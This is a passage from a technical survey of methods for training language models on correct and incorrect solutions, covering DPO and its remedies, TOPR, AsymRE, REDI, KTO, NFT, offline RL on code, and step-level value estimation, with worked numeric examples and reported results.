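- **Both curves fall while the gap widens.** This is displacement, which may be benign. The pass rate on held-out problems is the best way to find out.
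- **Both curves drop suddenly.** In Xu and colleagues' collapsed runs, this came with a surge in the size of the parameter updates and a fall in accuracy.
- **The model's top choices gain while every stored solution loses.** This is the pattern Ren and Sutherland found. It makes repeated phrases more likely, so it helps to read some outputs as well.
- **Entropy over the ten most likely tokens starts to fall.** Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread among them. Shi and colleagues found that it can rise harmlessly at first, as the tokens of the better response lose their lead. When it turns down while those tokens are still losing probability, other tokens are taking over.
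- **The ten most likely tokens lose total probability.** The model then samples more often from the long tail of unlikely tokens. Its outputs become more random and may switch between languages.

### Remedies and what they cost

The likelihood term from Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization directly rewards the correct solution, but that solution's probability can still fall. If the correct solution in the arithmetic example is 100 tokens long, the fall in its log-probability from −10 to −14 adds only 0.04 to a length-averaged term with α = 1. The DPO loss drops by 0.26, so the combined loss still improves. A larger α protects the correct solution more but also pulls the model harder towards the exact wording of the stored solutions, which Shi and colleagues' results suggest can be harmful. In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term stopped the refusal rate from dropping but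 raised it less than removing the problematic pairs did.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter remedy, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug*. It subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the correct solution is less likely than under the reference model:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(h-\alpha\max\left(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right)\right)\right]$$

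*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that α ranges from 5 to 500 in Pal and colleagues' work. Even with α = 5, the fall of 4 in the arithmetic example incurs a penalty of 20, which exceeds the 6 gained from the wider gap. The loss rises from 0.69 to 1.62 instead of falling to 0.44.

The penalty disappears once the correct solution is back at its original probability, so unlike the likelihood term, it doesn't keep pushing the model to copy that text. But it also penalises harmless drops in that probability, when other correct solutions become more likely instead. It protects only the solutions in the pool, needs a reference model and adds another coefficient to tune.

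The abbreviation DPOP refers to two different methods. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, uses it for a loss that penalises the reference model's own greedy response whenever the policy still finds the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. In the running example, the greedy response would be C, the response that gains probability from squeezing. On AlpacaEval 2, Sun's method scored 46.4% with a Llama model, compared with 41.8% for DPO. The method also penalises greedy responses that are good, a problem Sun leaves to future work. In tasks with a verifier, developers could check the greedy solution first and penalise it only if it is wrong.

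A lower learning rate makes each harmful step smaller without changing its direction. In the running example, a half-size step against D still lowers the pass rate to 0.27, compared with 0.24 for the full step. Problems develop more slowly and are easier to catch, but training takes longer or the model learns less from the same number of steps. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead proposes using an optimiser that discourages movement into regions where the loss curves steeply. It attributes squeezing to negative gradients that grow fastest in directions of steep curvature.

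Early stopping also limits the damage, provided developers stop at the right time. When Ren and Sutherland compared checkpoints of one model using GPT-3.5 as a judge, it rated the outputs after four epochs of DPO better than those after two in 69% of comparisons, and better than those after six in 63%. A second judge, Claude 3 Haiku, gave the same order with smaller margins. Choosing when to stop by held-out pass rate instead requires sampling new solutions for every check. Stopping early also means the model learns less from pairs that were still useful.

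Removing pairs of near-identical responses deals with the cause. Calculating CHES scores takes one pass through the dataset and no training, but the filter can discard a great deal of data. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Such strict filtering might not suit mathematics, because two solutions that differ in a single step can show exactly where the reasoning went wrong.

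Another remedy, which Ren and Sutherland tested, is to fine-tune on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely, so penalising them causes less squeezing. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the usual one. After both had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons against the usual one with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude.

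The method suits chat data, where the rejected response is often nearly as good as the preferred one. In mathematics, it would teach the model wrong solutions and rely on DPO to remove them again. There is less reason to take that risk if the wrong solutions are recent samples from the model itself, because they are already fairly likely under the model.

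## Weighting correct and incorrect solutions without pairs

A model can learn from failures without pairs if the loss gives each solution its own coefficient, positive for a correct solution and negative for an incorrect one. Training can then also use problems whose samples all failed, which can't supply a pair. But DPO reduces a pair's weight as the gap between its two solutions grows, and a loss without pairs lacks this safeguard, so it needs some other limit on how hard it penalises a failure.

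### An objective without a maximum

The simplest version gives a solution a reward $R$ of +1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't, and maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\,\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where μ is again the model that sampled the pool. In the running example, this is

$$J = 0.2\log\pi(A) + 0.1\log\pi(B) - 0.6\log\pi(C) - 0.1\log\pi(D)$$

The terms for A and B can't rise above zero, but those for C and D have no upper limit. Each time the probability of C halves, $J$ rises by 0.42, whether that probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3 or from one in a million to one in two million. As Le Roux and colleagues point out, $J$ can grow without limit as the probability of a single stored failure approaches zero. This can happen because a fixed pool still contains C after the model has stopped producing it.

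A high value of $J$ therefore doesn't imply a good policy. A policy that gives A and B probabilities of two thirds and one third, and C and D one in a million each, has a $J$ of about 9.5. Another policy almost always produces D, the rare wrong solution, and gives the other three a probability of $10^{-20}$ each. Its $J$ is higher, at about 13.8.

Training can lead to that second kind of policy if the pool comes from another model. With one adjustable score per solution, each step changes a score in proportion to $\mu(y)R(y) + 0.4\,\pi(y)$. Suppose the student starts with a probability of 0.90 for D and 0.05 for A. D's score then rises by 0.26 and A's by only 0.22, because the softmax shifts most of what C loses to D, the solution the student already produces most often. Although the verifier rejected D, it keeps gaining until the student produces nothing else. Filtering on the same pool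 would lower D's score from the first step.

### What a baseline does offline

With a fixed pool, subtracting a baseline $c$ from every reward changes what the training optimises. Correct solutions now have a weight of $1-c$ and incorrect ones a weight of $-(1+c)$, and Le Roux and colleagues show that the loss splits into these parts:

$$L_c(\pi) = \text{constant} + R^+\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+\|\pi) - R^-\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^-\|\pi) - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$$

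Here $\mu^+$ is the sampling model's distribution restricted to correct solutions, which is the filtering target, and $\mu^-$ is the same distribution restricted to incorrect ones. With rewards of ±1, $R^+$ and $R^-$ are the shares of correct and incorrect solutions, 0.3 and 0.7 in the example. The first divergence pulls the policy towards the filtering target, and the second pushes it away from the incorrect solutions. The third pulls the policy back towards the sampling model when the baseline $c$ is negative and pushes it further away when $c$ is positive. When π equals μ, this third divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the baseline does not affect the first step.

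Since μ is a mixture of $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, the three divergences reduce to two:

$$L_c(\pi) = \text{constant} + 0.3\,(1-c)\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+\|\pi) - 0.7\,(1+c)\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^-\|\pi)$$

Lowering the baseline $c$ towards $-1$ weakens the penalty on failures, but the loss has no lower bound while $c>-1$. At $c=-1$ the loss is bounded because the second term disappears, leaving only filtering, which discards the failures.

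Other researchers describe the same effect in different terms. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline below a group's average reward amounts to adding an imitation term for every sampled solution, right or wrong. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) interpret the effect as pessimism, the offline reinforcement learning principle of being cautious where data are sparse.

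Cao and colleagues also prove that, for off-policy training to stay at the best policy once it gets there, the update must do one of two things. It can multiply each solution's weight by π/μ, a ratio that becomes very noisy for long solutions, or it can subtract a KL penalty, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, from each reward and use the right baseline. At the KL target for β = 1 in the running example, the penalised reward is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 for A and B, and 0 + 0.42 = 0.42 for C and D. A baseline of 0.42 then gives all four solutions a weight of zero, whichever model sampled them. Some methods use regression to fit this equality between penalised reward and baseline directly, including the one that Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Advantage Matching*.

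Cao and colleagues' guarantee for the second approach requires data that cover every policy under consideration. With a lowered baseline, the data need only cover the policy used for comparison. The likelihood term in pair training relaxes DPO's requirements in much the same way and, like the lowered baseline, rewards imitation.

### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues' method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), keeps the failures but reduces their weight as the model stops producing them. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient algorithm, which multiplies each sample's gradient by its reward. TOPR's update is

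$$\nabla J_{\text{TOPR}} = \sum_{y\,\text{correct}} \mu(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\,\text{incorrect}} \mu(y)\,\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

Several other methods differ from it only in these weights:

| Method | Weight on a correct solution | Weight of the penalty on an incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1 | 0 |
| Plain ±1 objective | 1 | 1 |
| Importance sampling | π/μ | π/μ |
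| Truncated importance sampling | min(π/μ, 1) | min(π/μ, 1) |
| TOPR | 1 | min(π/μ, 1) |

If the probability of C falls from 0.60 to 0.06, its weight under TOPR falls to 0.1. C still makes up 60% of the pool, so its average penalty is 0.06, the same as fresh samples from the current model would give. TOPR caps the weight at 1, so a failure that has become more likely since sampling doesn't get an extreme weight.

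Correct solutions keep their full weight because it may matter most when the model is unlikely to produce them. If the probability of a correct solution A fell from 0.20 to 0.02, importance sampling would cut its weight to a tenth, and the probability would recover more slowly.

Le Roux and colleagues prove that TOPR's objective has an upper bound, and that it would have none if failures were given any fixed minimum weight above zero. In the running example, the policy that maximises the objective is the filtering target. Here too, then, the failures can help only by changing how a model with shared parameters reaches that policy and what it does on other problems.

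The TOPR paper tested its method by training Llama 3 8B on 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, in a single pass with no KL penalty or early stopping. The plain ±1 objective worked well at first, then collapsed, and most of the model's final outputs were degenerate. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping rule, made little progress because most solutions soon moved outside the clipping range. DPO did better but still scored well below TOPR. On MATH, with 32 solutions per problem, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's pass@1. TOPR is the method that clearly beat filtering in the GSM8K comparison described earlier.

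Some of what the model learned from failures was formatting. An output without the phrase "The answer is" counted as invalid, and of the four methods that used failures, only TOPR greatly reduced such outputs. Formatting also improved when Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge MATH solutions. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, while the share of judgements that a program couldn't read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If unreadable judgements counted as errors, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50% to 72%, so formatting accounts for a good part of the gain but not all.

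Truncating the ratio made little difference in the default set-up, where about a third of the solutions were incorrect and a standard limit on gradient size protected both versions. When 60% of the solutions were incorrect and the limit was much looser, untruncated importance sampling damaged the model, while TOPR still improved it.

On long reasoning, TOPR's penalty on failures could disappear before the model has learned much from it. The ratio π/μ is a product over tokens, so if every token in a 500-token failure becomes 1% less likely, the failure's weight falls to 0.007. In a 10,000-token failure, a drop of 0.05% per token has the same effect. Le Roux and colleagues limited solutions to 512 tokens, so their experiments did not cover long reasoning. TOPR also needs the sampling model's probabilities, which a pool from another developer's model may not include.

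### The balance between successes and failures

The baseline also determines how much of the total weight goes to correct solutions. If a share $p$ of the pool is correct, their effective share is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)\,(1+c)}$$

Le Roux and colleagues varied $c$ on two sets of 50,000 GSM8K solutions, one with 10% correct solutions and one with 50%. On both, TOPR was most accurate when the effective share was about 10% to 20%, and accuracy dropped markedly above 50%. The best range on MATH was similar. To reach 15% in the running example, each incorrect solution would need 2.4 times the weight of each correct one.

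One reason may be that most failures come from hard problems, which filtering underweights. If two problems have pass rates of 0.95 and 0.05 and the same number of samples, weighting all solutions equally gives both problems the same total weight. The baseline that produces the 15% share above would give the hard problem 2.2 times the weight of the easy one.

Choosing the solutions directly worked slightly better than adjusting the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with random failures. Over several rounds on GSM8K, this reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

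Giving each correct solution full weight matters more when there are so few of them. Truncated importance sampling matched TOPR when the effective share of correct solutions was high, and its best run was slightly more accurate. When the share was low, it couldn't recover correct solutions whose probability had fallen along with that of the other solutions.

### Asymmetric REINFORCE

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends giving successes more weight than failures. Its method, AsymRE, gives each solution a score $r(y)$ of 0 or 1 and weights $\log\pi(y)$ by $r(y)-V$, where $V$ is a baseline. It does not use the ratio $\pi/\mu$. Setting $V=0$ gives filtering, and $V=1$ trains only on failures.

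They worked out where training ends if the policy has one adjustable score per solution. When $V$ is below the sampling model's expected reward $V^\mu$, the final policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\;\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V)-\tau\big)}{V^\mu - V}$$

where the constant τ makes the probabilities add up to one. The expected reward in the running example is the pass rate, 0.30, and the formula gives these end points:

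| Baseline V | A (correct, sound) | B (correct, flawed) | C (common wrong) | D (rare wrong) | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 0 (filtering) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When $V$ is below zero, the method trains the model to imitate failures as well as successes. Above zero, it concentrates the model on the most common correct solution, and B disappears once $V$ reaches about 0.22. That is desirable here because B's reasoning is flawed, but the formula depends only on frequency and reward, so a sound solution would also disappear if the model seldom used it.

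Arnal and colleagues prove that the final policy's expected reward is at least as high as the sampling model's whenever $V$ is below $V^\mu$. When $V$ is at or above $V^\mu$, the guarantee no longer holds and the policy typically collapses onto a single solution. If $V$ is far enough above $V^\mu$, the starting policy can determine which solution remains. The plain ±1 objective corresponds to $V=0.5$, well above the pass rate of 0.30. This is why a student that started with a strong preference for D could end up producing only D.

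Even with this guarantee, the objective has no maximum. For any $V$ between 0 and 0.30, the log-probabilities of C and D keep falling without limit. The policy settles only because this analysis gives each solution its own score. In a real network, the same parameters affect every solution, so continuing to lower C's probability can still make the policy worse elsewhere.

A baseline that is too high can also remove the best solution when rewards are graded. Suppose a program that passes 60% of its tests has a probability of 0.5, one that passes them all has 0.1, and one that passes none has 0.4. The expected reward is 0.40. At $V=0.3$, the perfect program ends the first round with a probability of 0.10 and gains in later rounds. At $V=0.35$, it disappears in the first round, and new samples can't bring it back. A very low baseline avoids this risk but slows progress.

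The right baseline differs between problems. A baseline of 0.2 would exceed the expected reward on every problem the model solves less than 20% of the time. Implementations therefore set the baseline to each group's average reward minus a fixed amount.

Arnal and colleagues report that experiments with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B supported a low baseline. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently compared AsymRE with GRPO in online training on stale samples and found mixed results. AsymRE averaged 48.4% across seven benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher on four of them, including MATH-500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but lower on the competition problems in AMC and both years of AIME.

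The recommendation seems to contradict the results for TOPR, which did best when correct solutions had an effective share of 10% to 20%. A baseline equal to the expected reward gives them a share of exactly 50%, so the guarantee for AsymRE requires a share above 50%. The most likely explanation is that TOPR can start with a heavy penalty on failures because the penalty fades as they become improbable. In AsymRE, a stored failure keeps the same weight throughout training, so that weight has to be low from the start.

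### REDI

Xu and colleagues also use a fixed weight for failures. They arrived at their method, Reinforcement Distillation (REDI), from their DPO experiments, in which the smallest β gave the best peak accuracy. In the limit where β approaches zero, with the learning rate raised to compensate, a pair never loses weight, and its two halves become separate terms:

$$L_{\text{REDI}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]$$

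The data still consist of pairs, but each solution's weight is independent of the other solution in its pair, and the loss needs no reference model. Setting α to 0 gives filtering, and setting it to 1 weights correct and incorrect solutions equally.

With equal weights and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, accuracy on MATH-500 rose quickly to about 80.8% and then collapsed. At the same learning rate, training with α = 0.8 was as fast and stayed stable. Lower values did worse, with accuracy peaking at about 79.8% for α = 0.5 and staying near its starting level for α = 0.2. Doubling the learning rate at α = 0.5 made the total penalty on incorrect solutions larger than in the α = 0.8 run, but accuracy was still lower. The balance between the weights on correct and incorrect solutions therefore seems to matter more than the size of the penalty.

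In the successful run with α = 0.8, the log-probabilities of both correct and incorrect solutions fell steadily while accuracy improved. Xu and colleagues consider this decline benign, unlike the sudden drops that came with collapse.

These are the averages on five benchmarks, with the same training data as in the DPO and SimPO runs described earlier:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filtering, three epochs | 41.9% |
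| … then DPO | 47.2% |
| … then SimPO | 47.2% |
| … then equal weights (α = 1) | 47.7% |
| … then REDI (α = 0.8) | 48.3% |
| Filtering, five epochs | 45.8% |
| … then REDI (α = 0.8) | 49.5% |

As with DPO, the fair baseline is the model trained for five epochs on correct solutions alone, by which point accuracy had levelled off. REDI improved on that model by 3.7 points, which is still substantial. Some of this gain could come from REDI's additional epoch of training on correct solutions, but the flat result at α = 0.2 suggests that this alone would add little.

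REDI's advantage over the other methods that use incorrect solutions is less certain. It beat equal weighting by 0.6 points, but each average has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4. Those standard errors include only the randomness in sampling answers, not differences between training runs.

REDI also outperformed filtering on two other models, raising Llama-3.2-3B from 28.0% to 32.9% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 62.5% to 65.1%. Outside mathematics, accuracy rose from 28.3% with three epochs of filtering to 35.9% with REDI on GPQA's science questions, and from 7.1% to 19.9% on HumanEval's programming problems, although more filtering might also have produced part of those gains. Pass@16 rose on four of the five mathematics benchmarks but fell from 86.7% to 81.9% on AMC. Xu and colleagues take the pass@16 results as a sign that REDI doesn't narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but the drop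 on AMC makes this less clear.

The theory of AsymRE may explain why α = 0.8 was more stable than α = 1. Each problem in the paired data has one correct and one incorrect solution, so the expected reward is 0.5. If we ignore the averaging over tokens, equal weights (α = 1) correspond to $V=0.5$, where the guarantee ends, while α = 0.8 corresponds to $V=0.44$, where it still holds.

Lowering α doesn't give the loss a minimum, however, because with any α above zero the log-probability of a stored failure can fall without limit. Xu and colleagues prove that gradient descent on REDI's loss reaches a point where the gradient is small, but their proof assumes a finite minimum. The short training run, a single epoch with a falling learning rate, probably also contributed to the stability.

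### KTO and negative-aware fine-tuning

Two other methods change the formula for the penalty so that it fades without a separate rule. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, introduced in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. It compares the change in a solution's log-probability with $z$, an estimate of how far the whole policy has moved from the reference model, and maximises

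$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - z\right)\right) \text{ if correct}, \qquad \sigma\!\left(\beta\left(z-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right) \text{ if incorrect}$$

Both expressions lie between 0 and 1, so the gain from any one failure is limited. With β = 0.1 and $z$ near zero, the gradient weight on a failure shrinks to a fifth of its initial value once the failure's log-probability has fallen by 29. Separate weights for the two groups can correct an imbalance between successes and failures. But KTO also reduces the gradient weight on a correct solution that has become very unlikely, whereas TOPR keeps it at 1.

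Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) comes from *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Its starting point is that the sampling model is a mixture of its correct and incorrect solutions, $\mu = p\,\mu^+ + (1-p)\,\mu^-$, where $p$ is the pass rate. If the model in training represents $\mu^+$, this equation also determines the distribution of incorrect solutions:

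$$\pi^-(y) = \frac{\mu(y) - p\,\pi(y)}{1-p}$$

NFT trains π to give high likelihood to the correct solutions and $\pi^-$ to do the same for the incorrect ones. Both use ordinary fine-tuning losses, but the loss on $\pi^-$ makes incorrect solutions less likely under π. In the running example, the penalty on C starts at 0.43 times the weight of a correct solution, the same proportion as in GRPO. Once C's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the penalty is 0.03. As with TOPR, the best policy in this example is the filtering target.

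NFT was designed for online training, but its loss also works on a stored pool of solutions if the pool includes the sampling model's probabilities and enough solutions per problem to estimate $p$. If $\pi(y)$ rises above $\mu(y)/p$ for an incorrect solution $y$, $\pi^-$ becomes negative, so implementations must set a lower limit on $\pi^-$.

### Offline training on human-written programs

In programming, large pools of solutions are available without sampling from a language model. CodeNet, for example, contains millions of human submissions to programming problems and records whether each one worked. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models on CodeNet's Python submissions. A correct program received a reward of 1, one that failed its tests received −0.1 and one that didn't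 compile received −1, with values in between for programs that crashed or ran out of time. They put at least one correct and one incorrect program in every group of four and computed advantages as in GRPO.

For the model with 7 billion parameters, offline reinforcement learning was better than supervised fine-tuning on harder problems and worse on easy ones. These are its pass@1 scores on APPS+, a set of programming problems at three levels:

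| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Offline RL | 7.7% | 12.1% | 2.7% |

On competition problems, pass@10 rose from 8.2% to 11.5% with offline reinforcement learning and fell to 6.3% with fine-tuning. The model with 0.5 billion parameters gained little from offline reinforcement learning on APPS+. It did much better when Wu, Anand and colleagues replaced each advantage with its exponential, which gives failures a small positive weight, so the model learns to imitate them slightly instead of being penalised for them. Its pass@1 on interview problems was 2.2% with exponential weights, 1.9% with fine-tuning and 0.6% with ordinary advantages.

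A later study by some of the same researchers shows what happens when such training continues for longer. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, trained six models for ten epochs on 8,321 submissions to 609 problems, using one A100 GPU. They measured pass@1 on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems:

| Model | Time for ten epochs | Before training | Best epoch | After ten epochs |
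|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 35 min | 0% | 48% | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2 h 32 min | 13% | 54% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 2 h 45 min | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen 7B | 2 h 53 min | 64% | 79% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 5 h 32 min | 3% | 34% | 11% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6 h 23 min | 0% | 9% | 0% |

Some of these gains are probably much larger than the improvement in programming ability. Wu, Anand and colleagues measured 36.2% on MBPP for the untrained Qwen 0.5B model, not 0%, and their best training method reached 39.4%. In two examples from Anand and colleagues, the untrained model repeats the problem and then writes unrelated words, while the trained one writes a working function. Much of the jump from 0% to 48% may therefore come from learning to respond with code. The table also reports the best test score from ten epochs, and the study doesn't compare the method with fine-tuning on correct submissions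 alone.

The collapse fits the theory of the baseline. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so the baseline equals the average reward, the point at which AsymRE's guarantee stops holding. Training then reuses the same incorrect solutions with the same weight in every epoch.

Anand and colleagues found a warning sign of collapse in the variance of the log-probabilities the model gives to tokens in the stored programs. At learning rates of $10^{-6}$ or below, the variance finished under 0.12, and the models generally didn't improve. Two runs that collapsed to 0% accuracy ended with variances of about 3,224 and 4,095. In most of the best runs, the variance started low and rose as accuracy improved, then kept rising as the model broke down.

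A rising variance can therefore mean either that the model is learning or that it is about to collapse. Anand and colleagues suggest using the variance to decide when to stop training, but they did not test a stopping rule.

Anand and colleagues also tracked the gap between the model's score for its preferred token and its score for the token in the stored program. The gap began near zero, which suggests that the human-written programs were close to what the models would have written. During training it grew for both correct and incorrect programs, usually faster for the incorrect ones. When they continued training the best checkpoint of a Qwen 0.5B run on different submissions to the same problems, the gap returned to nearly zero and accuracy rose from 42% to 46%.

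## Choosing wrong solutions and locating their errors

The methods described so far give a whole solution one label, although most solutions mix sound and unsound steps. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) print a wrong solution in *Unearthing Gems from Stones* to the problem of adding up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. The model correctly finds 14 of them, from 105 to 196. It then adds 105 and 196 and gets 299 instead of 301, which gives a total of 2,093. Later it adds the numbers one by one and gets the correct total, 2,107, but returns to 2,093 at the end. Training that penalises this solution also penalises the correct count and the correct sum.

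Conversely, a solution that reaches the correct answer can contain a wrong step. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, by Setlur, Garg and colleagues, gives an example about a briefcase that weighs 4 pounds empty and 16 pounds full. The solution wrongly gives the full weight as 12 pounds, but then uses 12 pounds as the weight of the contents, which is right, and so reaches the correct answer. Filtering would keep this solution and train a model to imitate the mistake.

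### What a failure is worth in data

Setlur and colleagues (2024) measured how much correct and incorrect solutions each add to training. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions, to make training sets of about 8,000 to 128,000 problems. The error rates of 7-billion-parameter models trained on these solutions fell slowly as the training sets grew, roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. At those rates, doubling the data removes about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

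The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and up to four different correct ones per problem went into a new training set. Training the pretrained DeepSeekMath-7B on this set worked about as well as training it on twice as many problems with solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini. The self-written solutions were still better, by over one percentage point, when each problem had only one solution, so variety doesn't fully explain the gain. They were also more probable under the pretrained model, which probably made them easier to learn from.

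Adding more of the model's own solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. Setlur and colleagues suspected that the cause was flawed steps the answer check had missed. To test this, they found steps from which the model usually went on to a wrong answer and inserted them into accepted solutions, which still ended in the right answer. The model trained on these was less accurate than the one that had written the solutions. This shows that large numbers of misleading steps can harm a model, but not that they caused the original decline.

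Setlur and colleagues found that plain DPO on correct-incorrect pairs did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, even after they tuned β. Pairing each correct solution with the most different incorrect one helped somewhat. Per-step DPO, which cuts off the wrong solution after the step that appears to ruin it, worked well enough to match supervised training on eight times as many problems.

Accuracy improves so slowly with data that, at the fitted rates, a factor of eight means only about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH. Filtering had already achieved a factor of two, so using the failed solutions contributed a further factor of four, or 19% and 7% fewer errors than filtering. Comparing methods by number of problems also leaves out the extra sampling needed to find the harmful steps.

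### The value of a step

To find the harmful step, Setlur and colleagues estimate the chance of still getting the right answer after each step. In reinforcement learning terms, this is the step's value:

$$Q(x, y_{1:i}) = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid x,\, y_{1:i})$$

Here $y_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ steps of the solution. The estimate comes from sampling several continuations from that point and counting how many the verifier accepts. A step's advantage is the change in value that it causes:

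$$A_i = Q(x, y_{1:i}) - Q(x, y_{1:i-1})$$

Suppose a shop takes 25% off a $40 jacket and then adds 10% tax, and the model's pass rate on finding the final price is 0.30. The right answer is $33, but one solution gets $34. These are invented values for its steps:

| Step | Value after it | Advantage | Value, best of five | Advantage, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the first step) | 0.30 | | 0.83 | |
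| 1. The discount is $10 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.88 | +0.05 |
| 2. The reduced price is $30 | 0.40 | +0.05 | 0.92 | +0.04 |
| 3. The tax is 10% of $40, or $4 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.23 | −0.70 |
| 4. The final price is $30 + $4 = $34 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.23 |

The advantages in the third column add up to −0.30, the weight the whole solution would get if the baseline were the pass rate. A method that works on whole solutions applies that weight to all four steps. Step values instead give step 3 most of the negative weight and the first two steps some positive weight.

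The last two columns count a step as successful if at least one of five continuations is correct, which turns $q$ into $1-(1-q)^5$. Setlur and colleagues used this version because its estimates are less noisy when most steps are recoverable. Here it also makes the error in step 3 stand out more.

With a single best-of-five trial per step, the estimate is either 0 or 1, and the harmful step is taken to be the first one from which all five continuations fail. Self-Explore, by Hwang and colleagues, uses the same rule with four continuations and calls that step the first pit.

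The rule often picks the wrong step as the error. In the jacket example, with four continuations, it would correctly pick step 3 about 58% of the time and one of the two sound steps before it 28% of the time. With 32 continuations, it would almost never pick a sound early step, but at least one continuation would usually recover from the error in step 3, so the rule would pick step 4 in 81% of cases, although the addition there is correct. With that many samples, looking for the largest drop in value would work better.

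This may be why more sampling didn't help Hwang and colleagues. Increasing the continuations per step from 4 to 32 moved the average position of the first pit on MATH from 1.86 to 3.13, but Mistral-7B's accuracy went from 17.5% to 17.1% on MATH and from 71.0% to 70.1% on GSM8K. Their own explanation is that a model benefits from avoiding any step from which it seldom succeeds, even a valid one.

Step values can miss the same errors as the verifier that scores the continuations. Sampling exposes a flawed step only when that step leads to wrong answers often enough. If the flawed step in solution B of the running example nearly always leads to the right answer, it gets a high value.

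### From step values to a training objective

Setlur and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, per-step DPO has the same best policy as this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{A_i}{\beta}\right)\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1})\right]$$

This is advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. It imitates every step the reference model writes, giving more weight to steps with higher advantages. At each point in a solution, the best policy multiplies a step's original probability by $\exp(A_i/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy has the same form as the KL target for whole solutions, with a step's advantage in place of the final reward.

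Suppose that at step 3 of the jacket problem, the model correctly calculates the tax on $30 with probability 0.4 and wrongly calculates it on $40 with probability 0.6. The correct step has a value of 0.925 and an advantage of +0.525, while the wrong step has a value of 0.05 and an advantage of −0.35. At β = 0.5, the correct step gets a weight of 2.9 and the wrong one 0.5, which raises the probability of the correct step from 0.40 to 0.79.

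Both weights are positive, so the objective never penalises a step. The failures help identify which choices matter. Setlur and colleagues tested a version of this idea without DPO. They collected correct and incorrect solutions, ranked them by the advantage of their worst step, dropped the bottom half, and trained a model to imitate the rest. This worked better than ordinary filtering but worse than per-step DPO, so better selection explains only part of the benefit.

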